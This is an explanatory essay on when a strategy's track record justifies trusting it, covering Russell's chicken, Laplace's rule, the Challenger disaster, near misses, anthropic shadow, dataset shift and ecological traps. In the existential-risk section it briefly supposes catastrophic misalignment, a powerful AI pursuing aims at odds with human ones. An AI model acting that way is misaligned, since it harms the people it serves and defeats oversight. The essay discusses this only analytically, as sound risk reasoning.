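# Past success as a reason to trust a strategy when the causes of success may change

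## The argument from past success, and the premise it needs

An argument from past success defends a way of judging or acting because it has worked before. People argue this way for medical treatments, investment rules, forecasting methods and ordinary habits of caution, and often they are right to. The argument goes wrong when the causes of the past success are absent from the new problem. This difficulty is related to the problem of induction, the philosophical question of whether past experience gives any reason for beliefs about the future, but it is narrower. Someone can be sure that the laws of nature will hold tomorrow and still doubt that the causes behind a good record are still operating.

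The usual illustration comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell observed that animals expect repetition much as people do. Farm animals, for example, look for food when they see the person who normally feeds them. In his illustration, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then one day kills it. Russell remarked that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken.

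Russell's chicken was right that the farmer had fed it every day. Its mistake was to treat the meals as an independent regularity, when they were one stage in raising a bird to eat. The same plan produced the meals and the killing, and on the last day nothing about the farmer need have changed except that he now judged the bird heavy enough. A few lines later, Russell illustrated a more refined view with a different example. The rule "unsupported bodies in air fall" has exceptions, since balloons and aeroplanes rise, but the laws of motion and gravitation explain both the falling and the rising. A rule that covers both the feeding and the killing might be "farmers feed chickens until they are worth killing".

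The physicist David Deutsch (1997), in *The Fabric of Reality*, retold the story to show how much a prediction depends on an explanation. To expect more food, he argued, the chicken must already have had some idea of why the farmer came, perhaps that he was fond of chickens. If the farmer starts bringing larger meals, the chickens have even less to fear if he is fond of them, but slaughter is close if he is fattening them. The same observation therefore supports opposite predictions. Deutsch went much further and concluded that observations never justify predictions, whereas Russell thought that repetition makes a further instance more probable, though never certain. The example holds whichever of them is right. Either explanation of the farmer's visits would lead the chicken to expect a meal on every day before the last, so another meal is no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

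### The argument in three lines

Give the chicken a policy, then: run to the farmer whenever he appears. It has paid off every time. A defence of the policy, written out in full, would go like this:

1. The strategy did well on past problems.
2. What made it do well is also at work in the new problem.
3. So it will do well on the new problem.

People who argue from past success tend to state the record and the conclusion but leave out the mechanism premise, which is that the causes of the success are still in place. Even when they are, a strategy can fail through bad luck, so the conclusion should be only that it will probably do about as well as before.

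A record of past success does not establish the mechanism premise, which is that whatever caused those successes is also present in the new case. The record lists only occasions and results. A chicken fed every morning for a hundred days has the same record whether the farmer is kind or plans to eat it, and the same is true after two hundred days. Some records do provide evidence about causes, for instance when a strategy has succeeded under very different conditions, but that evidence comes from the variety of the conditions, and the number of successes alone would not have been enough.

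Russell's discussion of the sunrise shows how this problem differs from the general problem of induction. Russell wrote that we may explain why we expect the sun to rise by appealing to the laws of motion: the earth is a rotating body, and it will keep rotating unless something outside interferes. We might then doubt whether anything will interfere, or whether the laws of motion will still hold tomorrow. Russell called only the doubt about the laws interesting, but the doubt about interference matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on a strategy. Russell's chicken dies because the local arrangement that had kept it fed changes, while the laws of nature stay the same.

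Catching a ball is a better everyday example than the chicken because we understand well why it succeeds. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), a review of research on simple decision rules, describes how a baseball outfielder can catch a ball using the gaze heuristic. A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores some of the available information. The outfielder looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player ignores the ball's initial speed, distance and spin, the wind, and air resistance, but still ends up where the ball lands. A strategy is a way of acting on a class of problems, and it may consist of one heuristic or several. For example, an outfielder might use the gaze heuristic for high balls and simply charge at low ones. A strategy's track record is its observed results on past problems, such as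 a season's catches and misses. Its mechanism is the causal process by which it produces its result in given circumstances. For the gaze heuristic, the mechanism is the geometry that brings a runner who keeps the angle constant to the landing place.

The words "in given circumstances" matter. Gigerenzer and Brighton specify that the gaze heuristic in its simplest form works if the ball is already high in the air. A player who has caught every high ball for a year therefore has an excellent record, but it is little evidence that the heuristic will work for a ball just leaving the bat. We can find this limit by studying the geometry, but not by counting the catches. Researchers in their field study in which environments a strategy succeeds or fails, "and why", which requires identifying the mechanism.

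### Where the question comes from

The question took its present form in a debate about what rationality is, in an online community devoted to clear thinking where a popular slogan held that "rationalists should win". *Rationality is systematized winning* (Yudkowsky, 2009) traces the slogan to Newcomb's Problem, in which a predictor called Omega, which has been right 99 times out of 100, offers a player two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Many philosophers say to take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and together they always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. But if Omega is equally accurate about both kinds of player, those who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Yudkowsky argued that if supposedly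 irrational people beat you systematically and predictably, you should reconsider what you call rational.

That is a sensible warning against taking comfort in good procedure while losing, but it is less clear that it can serve as a test for choosing methods. In a 2023 remark that a reader copied under the post, Yudkowsky retreated to a weaker formulation, that a person's winnings are a sanity check on how rational they can claim to have been.

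In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) criticize the stronger version. They write as AI safety researchers who have to make decisions about the long-term future and have often heard that the way to choose between norms of rationality is to "pick the ones that win". They reply that "winning" gives very little guidance without assumptions that winning cannot itself provide. One of the several meanings of "winning" they consider is having worked well in the past.

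Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that past performance matters only as a possible source of information about future performance. So we should trust a heuristic because of its record only to the extent that we have reason to think mechanisms similar to those that made it work are at play in the current problem. Their example is "go with your gut", which is a plausible rule for judging people but a poor one for picking stocks. A rough knowledge of psychology makes it unsurprising that human intuition would track character fairly well and share prices badly.

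Their own examples of the reasoning they criticise are instructive, partly because one of them is more careful than the slogan. Clifton and DiGiovanni quote Gregory Lewis, who argued that better-than-chance results on hard geopolitical forecasts warrant some trust in similar guesses about which actions tend to be better than others. Lewis gave a reason: "the challenges are similar between both". That clause is the mechanism premise, stated openly. Whether it is true is another matter, but Lewis can't be accused of leaving it out, and the disagreement with him is about whether the two tasks really are alike in the respects that produced the good forecasts. (Clifton and DiGiovanni say that they are unsure whether he meant the argument in the way they discuss.)

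The premise requires only a vague belief about causes, not a detailed model, but there must be some reason for that belief. The reason cannot always be another track record, or a regress begins. One might object that even this asks too much, since people rely on many things without knowing how they work, and some good forecasters deliberately avoid theories about causes. They instead choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases, and apply its frequency to the new case. But Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that even the humblest forecaster has to choose a reference class, and that it is hard to see how to do so without some belief, however vague, about whether similar mechanisms generated the cases in it. For example, a commuter who wonders whether tonight's train will be late can look up how often trains have been late this year, but she will get different answers if she counts only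 evening trains, or only evening trains in snow. If she picks the snowy evenings, it is because she thinks that snow delays trains.

### Why existential risk is the hard case

The missing premise matters little for trains and fly balls. The commuter will find out tonight whether she chose the right cases, and she can choose again tomorrow. An existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, allows no second chance. One example is an asteroid large enough to wipe out the species. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) also counts outcomes such as a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a world locked into some terrible condition for good. Ord writes that such risks therefore call for "foresight rather than trial and error".

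Most of our trusted ways of handling danger come from trial and error. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, lists the dangers that shaped human attitudes to risk, including wild animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, industrial accidents, epidemics and the two world wars. Such disasters have happened many times, and people adjusted after each one, but none came close to determining the fate of the species. Bostrom thought there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from the rare possibility of a comet or asteroid impact.

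Nobody, then, has watched a strategy fail against an existential risk. Humanity's survival shows only that no existential catastrophe has happened. It doesn't show whether any given precaution prevented one or there was nothing to prevent, so it doesn't establish that many strategies have succeeded.

People can observe only proxies, which they use in place of the outcomes they care about, as a school uses exam marks in place of understanding. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that they have no direct observations of the outcomes that matter to them, such as "did this intervention on an advanced AI system lead to a catastrophic outcome?" The gap is wider still for a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to effects on the far future, because nobody has seen how any decision turned out for everyone it will ever affect. Clifton and DiGiovanni grant for the sake of argument that we can judge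 by proxies whether our practices have worked. Even then, the argument still lacks the mechanism premise, which now has to cover the step from the proxy to the real outcome as well as the step from old problems to new ones.

The lack of repeated trials separately weakens the argument from past success. Mathematical results show that someone who tries various strategies and keeps the ones that have done best will approach the best achievable performance in the long run. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that these results assume unlimited attempts, so that a learner who falls into a trap can try again, and that some events in the long-term future would permanently rule out further attempts. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a post from the community that made the slogan popular, makes a similar point about catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues aims disastrously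 at odds with human ones. People will not get to observe that problem and then try again. A forager can learn from her own experiments which mushrooms taste bad, but she knows which ones are deadly only because other people have died from eating them, and humanity as a whole has no others whose mistakes it could learn from.

Any record cited in favour of a strategy for existential risk must therefore come from a different kind of problem. Even a very good record is relevant only if the mechanism premise holds, and existential risk is the one area where we won't learn from events that we were wrong about that premise until it is too late to help.

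### Working, and being justified

Whether a strategy will work is a separate question from whether a person is justified in using it. Russell illustrated this kind of distinction with an example about swans. A man who has seen a great many swans, all of them white, may conclude that probably all swans are white. Some swans are black, but Russell held that the man's argument might still be perfectly sound, because probability is relative to the data one has, and improbable things happen. If the man also learned that colour varies a great deal within many species, he ought to be less confident, but that would not show that he had misjudged his earlier data.

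The same distinction applies to the chicken, whose prediction was false but whose reasoning may have been reasonable. If it had nothing to go on but its past meals, Russell's own principle makes it reasonable to expect another. That expectation would not have been reasonable if the chicken had noticed what happened to the older birds.

A strategy can also succeed when there was no good reason to use it, as when a gambler stakes his savings on a lucky number and wins. Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised this point against the slogan, arguing that a rational agent maximises expected performance, while actual performance depends partly on things outside its control. Another reader warned that people whose plans failed would then say that their expected performance was great. The reply in the thread, which seems right, was that expectations need grounds of their own, and that a plan's failing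 badly should make us suspicious of the expectations behind it.

If the mechanism premise is true, the strategy will probably work again, whether or not anyone has reason to believe the premise. Someone who has good reason to believe it is justified in relying on the record, even if the premise later turns out to be false. With trains, people's beliefs about the premise soon match the truth, because people keep seeing results and adjusting their beliefs. With existential risk, nobody can wait for the result, so people can usefully argue beforehand only about whether there are good reasons to believe that the old causes are still at work.

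## What a run of successes shows if nothing changes

Suppose the mechanism premise is true, so the strategy will operate as it did before, on the same kind of problems, and only its reliability is unknown. An unbroken record is then evidence that it is reliable, but a short record is weaker evidence than people tend to think, and simple arithmetic shows how much weaker.

The classic tool is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If a strategy has succeeded s times in n attempts, the rule gives the chance of success on the next attempt as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt does not influence the others. He also assumed that, before seeing any results, we treat every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

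We can derive the rule for an unbroken record without calculus. We throw a ball at random onto a line one metre long, and its distance in metres from the left end represents the strategy's unknown chance of success. We then throw another ball for each attempt, and the attempt succeeds if that ball lands to the left of the first one. After n successes, the first ball is the furthest right of the n + 1 balls on the line, so the next attempt fails only if the new ball lands further right than all of them. Each of the n + 2 balls is equally likely to be the furthest right, so the chance of failure is 1/(n + 2).

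Laplace, who invented the rule, applied it to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are far better for someone who understands what regulates the days and the seasons. He therefore thought of the rule as an answer for people who know only the record.

The assumption about starting beliefs is the weakest part. Before any attempts, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success, which is an odd thing to believe about a new aircraft or a new drug. Statisticians can avoid the assumption by asking how high the failure rate could be without making the record very surprising. If the failure rate is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm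 of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 100 successes and no failures, a failure rate of about 3% is still plausible.

### Twenty-four flights

By January 1986, NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 missions in five years, according to the technology site Motherboard, and had returned from every one. The night before Challenger's launch that month, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the booster rockets, warned NASA about the cold and urged it to postpone. NASA went ahead with the launch. Hot gas burned through a joint in one of the boosters, and all seven people on board died.

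Laplace's rule gives a chance of 25/26, or about 96%, that the flight after those 24 would succeed. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 12%. A machine that failed on 4% or 12% of its flights would not normally be considered safe, and the risk of at least one failure grows over a longer programme. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next 24 flights would all succeed was 25/49, or 51%.

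The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

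The flight record could hardly decide between the two camps, because 24 clean flights were likely on either view.

| Chance of losing the vehicle on each flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (NASA management) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 8.5 (the 95% upper bound) | 5% |

Someone who began by thinking the managers and the engineers equally likely to be right would, after 24 clean flights, have favoured the managers by only 56 to 44. A single loss is a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers', so after Challenger the same person should have favoured the engineers by nearly 800 to one. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, NASA would have needed some 300,000 of them without a loss, which is more than eight centuries of daily launches. (The Shuttle in the end flew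 135 missions and lost two vehicles, about 1 in 68.)

Management's confidence therefore had to come from something other than the flight record. A range safety officer had studied all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, since the total included early design errors, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubles the risk per flight. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for crewed vehicles the agency relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman pointed out that this was inconsistent, because they defended the approach by citing the historically high rate of mission success. It is hard to see why the record of 24 Shuttle flights should count as evidence if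 the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights does not.

Feynman's figures for the Shuttle's main engines show what happens when one of Laplace's assumptions fails. The engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, because engineers had been finding and fixing faults. An average over the whole period would make the engines look worse than they had become. From the later figures, Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds might bring at least one surprise, which works out at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The risk from faults that engineers had found but not yet fixed had to be added to that estimate.

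The commission learned that the rubber seals in the booster joints, called O-rings, had eroded on earlier flights, and that officials had treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort about the next. With one bullet, six chambers and a fresh spin before every shot, the chance of dying is 1 in 6 on every pull. After nine safe pulls, a player who knew nothing about revolvers and applied Laplace's rule would estimate it at 1 in 11. His reasoning from the record would be sound, but someone who had looked at the gun would know the risk was higher. If nobody spins the cylinder again, each safe pull makes the next one more dangerous, because the bullet must be in one of the remaining chambers.

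### Nearly always right

The success rate used so far is a poor measure of a strategy when failures are rare but serious. Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, imagines a security guard in a building that almost never attracts thieves. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops getting up to look. His new heuristic is right 99.9% of the time, but he is now useless, because a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do the same job.

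Suppose the guard hears one noise a night, and one night in 1,000 it is a burglar. In invented prices, a missed burglar costs 5,000, and getting up to check costs 1 and always prevents the theft. Ignoring every noise then costs an average of 5 a night, while checking every noise costs 1. A guard who ignores every noise is right 999 times in 1,000, but he loses five times as much on average as one who always checks.

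If a missed burglar cost only 500, ignoring the noises would cost an average of half a unit a night, less than checking, so the lazy guard's policy would be the better one. At the original costs, the two policies break even when one noise in 5,000 is a burglar. A guard would need about 15,000 nights without a burglar, or 41 years, to show from his own experience that the rate was lower than that, using the 95% bound.

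His employer will want to judge him much sooner. Over a single year, the guard who ignores everything has a 69% chance of meeting no burglar. If none comes, he has cost nothing and his diligent colleague has cost 365, so an employer who compares their results after a year will probably keep the wrong man. In a story Alexander tells, the same kind of mistake is repeated for centuries. A volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of the queen's advisers honestly try to read the signs, while others just repeat that it is not erupting. The honest ones sometimes raise false alarms and lose favour. When the volcano erupts after five hundred years, only the repeaters are left.

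He also draws a lesson about agreement among experts. Suppose a rule of thumb gives 99.9% confidence that nothing will happen, and several experts who seem independent then say that nothing will. A listener may raise his confidence to 99.999%. But if all the experts were using the same rule, they have told him nothing new, and he should have stayed at 99.9%.

### The best of 1,024

The queen in Alexander's story saw only the advisers who had kept their posts, and the same thing happens wherever records are filtered before anyone reads them. Suppose 1,024 people forecast ten yes-or-no events by tossing coins. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will, and that perfect record will attract clients. Laplace's rule gives this forecaster an 11/12, or 92%, chance of getting the next forecast right, and the upper bound on the error rate is 26%, but the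 true chance of being right is 50%.

Both formulas are correct, but their input is that a particular forecaster was right ten times in a row. In fact, the best of 1,024 forecasters was right ten times in a row, which would be unremarkable even if none of them had any skill. The number of competitors matters as much as the number of successes, but readers usually see only the successes.

A perfect record is still evidence of skill. Suppose one of the 1,024 forecasters has real skill and is right nine times in ten, while the rest guess. He has a 35% chance of getting all ten forecasts right, and the other 1,023 will on average produce one perfect record by luck. Someone who meets a forecaster with a perfect record should therefore think he is nearly three times as likely to be a guesser as the expert. But before seeing the record, the odds were 1,023 to one that he was a guesser, so the ten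 successes greatly raised the chance that he is skilled. The easiest way to tell is to ask for ten more forecasts, since the skilled forecaster still has a 35% chance of a second perfect ten and a guesser has less than one in a thousand.

### Near misses

Filters also affect single results, when people record a close call as a success. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. The eroded O-rings fit that definition. On one earlier flight the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring would fail only when cut to a full radius. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman called this a strange use of the term, because the designers had not expected the O-rings to erode at all. Engineers design a bridge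 to bear three times its expected load to allow for loads and flaws that nobody foresaw. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people generally read close calls in this way. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss similarly to the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager who failed. Luck made the difference between the near miss and the failure, so participants were in effect rating the managers' luck.

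In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Two groups received the same data about failures, but one also read a paragraph about past near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them. The researchers distinguished this feeling from the statistical risk that people calculate, and found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This makes the riskier choices hard to defend as a sensible response to evidence, even though a danger that has passed several times without harm may really be smaller.

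How close a near miss looks to disaster also makes a difference. In a hurricane experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about an earlier near miss with no harmful consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past. A near miss with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this effect. The risk communication consultant Sandman (2014) reads the research as discouraging for anyone who wants to use near misses as warnings. He concludes that a near miss that seems to show good defences makes people careless, and one that seems to show luck leaves them about as careful as people who have heard of none.

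Sandman also offers the best defence of the ordinary reaction. Safety professionals know roughly how often a near miss turns into an accident, so they expect more accidents when near misses increase. Other people often don't know that rate, and each harmless near miss is evidence that it is low. A worker who has "almost" blown up a tank hundreds of times may reasonably suspect that the tank is hard to blow up.

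We can use Laplace's rule to check how far this defence holds. Suppose that losing a Shuttle takes two steps, in which a seal erodes and the erosion then goes all the way through, and that we apply the rule to each step separately. If all 24 flights were clean, the chance of erosion on the next flight is 1/26. The chance that erosion would be fatal is 1/2, because there have been no cases to learn from, so the risk is about 1.9%. If eight of the 24 flights had eroded seals but still came home, the chance of erosion is 9/26, the chance that it would be fatal drops to 1/10, and the risk is about 3.5%. (Both figures are below the simple rule's 1 in 26 because assuming two steps lowers the initial estimate of risk.) The worker is right that eight harmless erosions make erosion look less deadly. But they still nearly double the estimated risk compared with eight clean flights, and this difference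 is lost if all 24 flights are recorded simply as successes. If engineers already knew from tests that one erosion in ten is fatal, the near misses would multiply the estimated risk by nine.

### Records that only survivors can read

Some bad results would leave no one to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) examines how this affects estimates of the risk from natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Scientists base these estimates largely on traces of past events. In the paper's simplest model, P is the chance that a catastrophe happened in a given past period, and Q is the chance that humanity would survive it.

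Suppose the chance of a catastrophe, P, is one half, and the chance that people survive it, Q, is one tenth. Out of 200 planets like ours, the catastrophe strikes 100, and people survive on ten of those, so 110 planets still have inhabitants. Only ten of the 110, or 1 in 11, have a catastrophe in their past. Inhabitants who estimate the chance from inhabited planets alone will get 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody can survive an event, no inhabited planet will have one in its past, however common the event is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates of such events that rest on history alone. They thought other evidence could help. For example, astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes, including dangerous ones that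 have never hit anything.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could have observed some histories, but argues that this does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk from the historical record. Rose (2024), in a forum post with the same title, found Thomas largely persuasive, and a commenter on the post named Trammell gave a worked example. Suppose that the yearly risk of an eruption that would kill everyone is either 1/2 or 1/10, and that we initially think these equally likely. We survive the first year. The chance of surviving was 1/2 if the risk was higher and 9/10 if it was lower, so our confidence in the higher risk should fall from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 36%. We would make the same adjustment about rain after a dry day, even though we would have been alive to observe rain.

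The two sides differ over whether our own survival is part of the evidence. If we take our survival for granted, a history without a fatal eruption was certain on either hypothesis, so our confidence stays at 1/2. If we treat our survival as something that might not have happened, it favours the lower risk. The second approach seems right, because people were less likely to be around today if eruptions were frequent. Trammell granted that someone who sets the chance of an eruption equal to its past frequency of zero will underestimate it, but so will someone who has never seen rain and sets the chance of rain at zero. The mistake in both cases is equating the chance with the past frequency, which Laplace's rule avoids because its estimate, 1/(n + 2), is never zero.

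Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, objected that the example has only one planet. With two planets, confidence in the higher risk falls only to 38.5% on one common view about how to reason about one's place among all observers. Trammell replied that the remaining gap arises because people who hold this view start out more pessimistic, before seeing any evidence. Finnveden found this compelling and had already doubted that the effect could be large. They agreed that one could construct a theory of observers that would restore the shadow, but Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for one.

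Even if the critics are right, a history of survival is only as informative as an ordinary clean record. The long survival of the human species, or the decades of nuclear deterrence without a nuclear war, would then be evidence of safety in the way that 24 successful Shuttle flights were. They would put the same kind of upper bound on the risk, and that bound would hold only if the mechanism behind the outcomes stayed the same.

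### Surviving and tracking

Philosophers of science have had a related argument about why scientific theories are so successful. Some hold that this success would be a miracle unless the theories were at least approximately true. Bas van Fraassen replied in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the success is no miracle, because theories compete fiercely and scientists discard the ones that make bad predictions, so the theories that remain are successful ones. He compared this to a mouse running from a cat. Species that failed to cope with their enemies died out, which explains why the mouse runs, whether or not it recognises the cat as its enemy.

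This explains well why the theories in our textbooks, taken together, have good records, but not why any particular one does. If a basketball club admits only tall players, its admissions policy explains why everyone on the team is tall, but to explain why the centre is tall we need to know about her parents and her diet. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a strategy needs this second kind of explanation, because a record that comes only from discarding the failures gives no reason to expect another success. Van Fraassen's selection explanation also fits the lucky forecaster among the 1,024, who can expect to be right only half the time from now on.

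Van Fraassen thought that the successful theories had latched on to real regularities in nature and were not just lucky. He denied only that they must also be true about things nobody can observe. His account therefore allows a distinction between strategies that have merely survived and strategies that track something, and this distinction matters more here than it did in his debate. A strategy tracks something when its output depends on the feature of the world that decides whether it succeeds. We can tell the difference by asking what the strategy would have done if the facts had been different. The outfielder would have run further if the wind had carried the ball further, but the guard in his chair would have gone on with his crossword even if the noise had been a burglar.

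Enough trials will separate skill from luck. After ten rounds, we expect one of the 1,024 coin-tossers to have a perfect record. After twenty, the expected number is about 0.001, so a forecaster who is still perfect almost certainly has some skill. However, the trials must be ones in which a strategy with no skill would fail. A thousand nights without a burglar don't show whether a guard would notice one. Selection also favours only what helped in the conditions under which it took place. Predation by cats has made mice very good at escaping cats, but this doesn't help them avoid mousetraps.

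## What it means for the mechanism to change

People who rely on a track record may find that a familiar danger has become more common or that a new kind of danger has appeared. A mouse faces the first change when it moves to a barn with more cats, and the second when it meets its first mousetrap. People can adjust the old results for a familiar danger becoming more common, but not for a new kind of danger.

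We can distinguish these changes with some notation. Let x be the situation someone faces, a the strategy they use, and y the result. P(x) is how often each situation comes up. P(y | x, a), the probability of y given x and a, is how likely each result is when someone uses the strategy in that situation. A strategy's success rate is the average of P(success | x, a) over all situations, weighted by P(x).

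An old success rate can mislead in three ways. The mix of situations, P(x), may change. The way results depend on the situation and the strategy, P(y | x, a), may change, so that the same strategy in the same situation has a different chance of success. Or both may stay the same, but the result that matters may no longer be y, the one people measured.

Suppose a clinic has given a drug for an infection to 80 young patients and 20 old ones. The drug cured 72 of the young (90%) and 10 of the old (50%), or 82% overall. A second clinic, where 80% of patients are old, wants to predict its own cure rate. If the drug works equally well at each age in both clinics, the second clinic can reweight the first clinic's results. Each patient's weight is their age group's share of patients at the second clinic divided by its share at the first, which is 1/4 for the young and 4 for the old. The 72 young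 cures then count as 18 and the 10 old cures as 40, so the second clinic should expect to cure 58% of its patients.

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift and the correction importance weighting, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits both to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), the correction needs only new cases whose results are still unknown, so the second clinic can count its patients by age before it has treated any of them. But most of the weight falls on 20 old patients, which makes the corrected figure about as uncertain as one from 30 patients at the new clinic. If the second clinic also treats children, whom the first never saw, the correction fails because the weight for a child has zero in the denominator. The textbook *Dive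 into Deep Learning* (2021) sets such a weight to infinity.

Now suppose the patients stay the same but the bacteria become resistant, and the drug cures only 40% of young patients. This changes how cure depends on age. Reweighting the old results will not produce the new cure rate, because the old rate for young patients no longer holds. The clinic needs new results or other evidence, such as a laboratory test of the bacteria.

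Finally, suppose the clinic counted a patient as cured if the fever had gone after three days, but patients care about whether the infection comes back within a year. The record may be accurate about fevers, but using it to forecast relapses requires knowing how often patients relapse after their fever has gone. Measuring that rate means following at least a few of them for a year. If nobody has done this, the rate has to be estimated from theory.

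So we can correct the record only for a change in the mix, and only where it contains enough cases of each kind. But whether a change counts as one in the mix or in the mechanism depends on how we describe the situation. If the first clinic had tested every infection for resistance, it could have made resistance part of x. The cure rates for resistant and susceptible infections might then have stayed the same while only the proportions of the two kinds changed. People often fail to note the feature that will matter later because it has never varied before, and in that case the record has no cases to reweight.

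### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies grow up in water, and once they become winged adults, the females have only a short time to find water again and lay their eggs. Light reflected from a smooth, flat surface such as water vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction, and mayflies find water by heading for this horizontally polarised light. Few strategies have a longer record of success, since every mayfly alive descends from an unbroken line of mothers whose eggs survived.

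Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six species that were mating over a road near a mountain creek in Hungary and laying their eggs on it. To find what attracted the insects, they laid different materials on the asphalt and counted landings on patches ten centimetres square. In fourteen half-minute counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, ten on shiny white plastic and four on aluminium foil. Light from the black plastic was 55% polarised, against 31% for dry asphalt and less than 10% for the white plastic and for matt black cloth. Neither warmth nor darkness could explain the difference in landings, because the black plastic was no warmer than the other materials, and the matt black cloth was about as dark but attracted almost no mayflies.

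An asphalt road can even attract mayflies more strongly than the creek does, because the light it reflects is more horizontally polarised. Some of the light that enters the water comes back out vertically polarised and partly cancels the horizontal polarisation from the surface, whereas asphalt absorbs the light that enters it. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs laid on the road die.

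Biologists call this an ecological trap. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines such traps as poor choices of habitat based on cues that used to go with good habitat. In the notation above, x is a strongly polarising surface under an open sky, a is laying eggs on it, and y is whether they hatch. Before there were roads, nearly every such surface was water. Now some are asphalt, so P(hatch | x, a) has fallen, although the mayfly's eyes and habits have not changed. The mayflies the researchers watched apparently could not tell asphalt from water. An entomologist can, and would describe the same events as a change in the mix of surfaces, since eggs hatch in water and die on asphalt as they always did.

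Natural selection might eventually correct the mistake, but Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population can die out first. Individual animals may be unable to learn either, because some traps allow only one response in a lifetime, as *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out. The overall harm to mayflies is less certain. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* concludes that the Danube bridge it studied is unlikely to threaten the population by itself, but leaves open whether such traps reduce the number of mayflies in a river.

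### Regularities that break when people rely on them

In economics, a regularity can fail because a government begins to use it. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Forecasting models that included this relationship did well, and they implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the models' forecasting record gave no support to that conclusion.

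His explanation starts with a seller who sees the price of her own goods but not the general level of prices. When her price rises more than she expected, she can't tell whether customers want more of what she makes, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not, so she hedges by producing a little more. When inflation is unexpectedly high, many sellers do this at once and output rises.

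Suppose that sellers expect inflation of 2%, and that each percentage point above this raises output by half a point. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and in a year with no inflation it is 1% below. An economist who plots many such years will find a reliable line and predict that 6% inflation keeps output 2% above trend. If the government then holds inflation at 6%, the prediction may come true at first. But once sellers expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises them and output returns to trend. Nobody could see from the data that sellers' expectations were part of the mechanism, because average inflation had never changed. Lucas's model also implies that if general prices become more erratic, sellers will respond less to any given surprise, so the slope of the line will change too.

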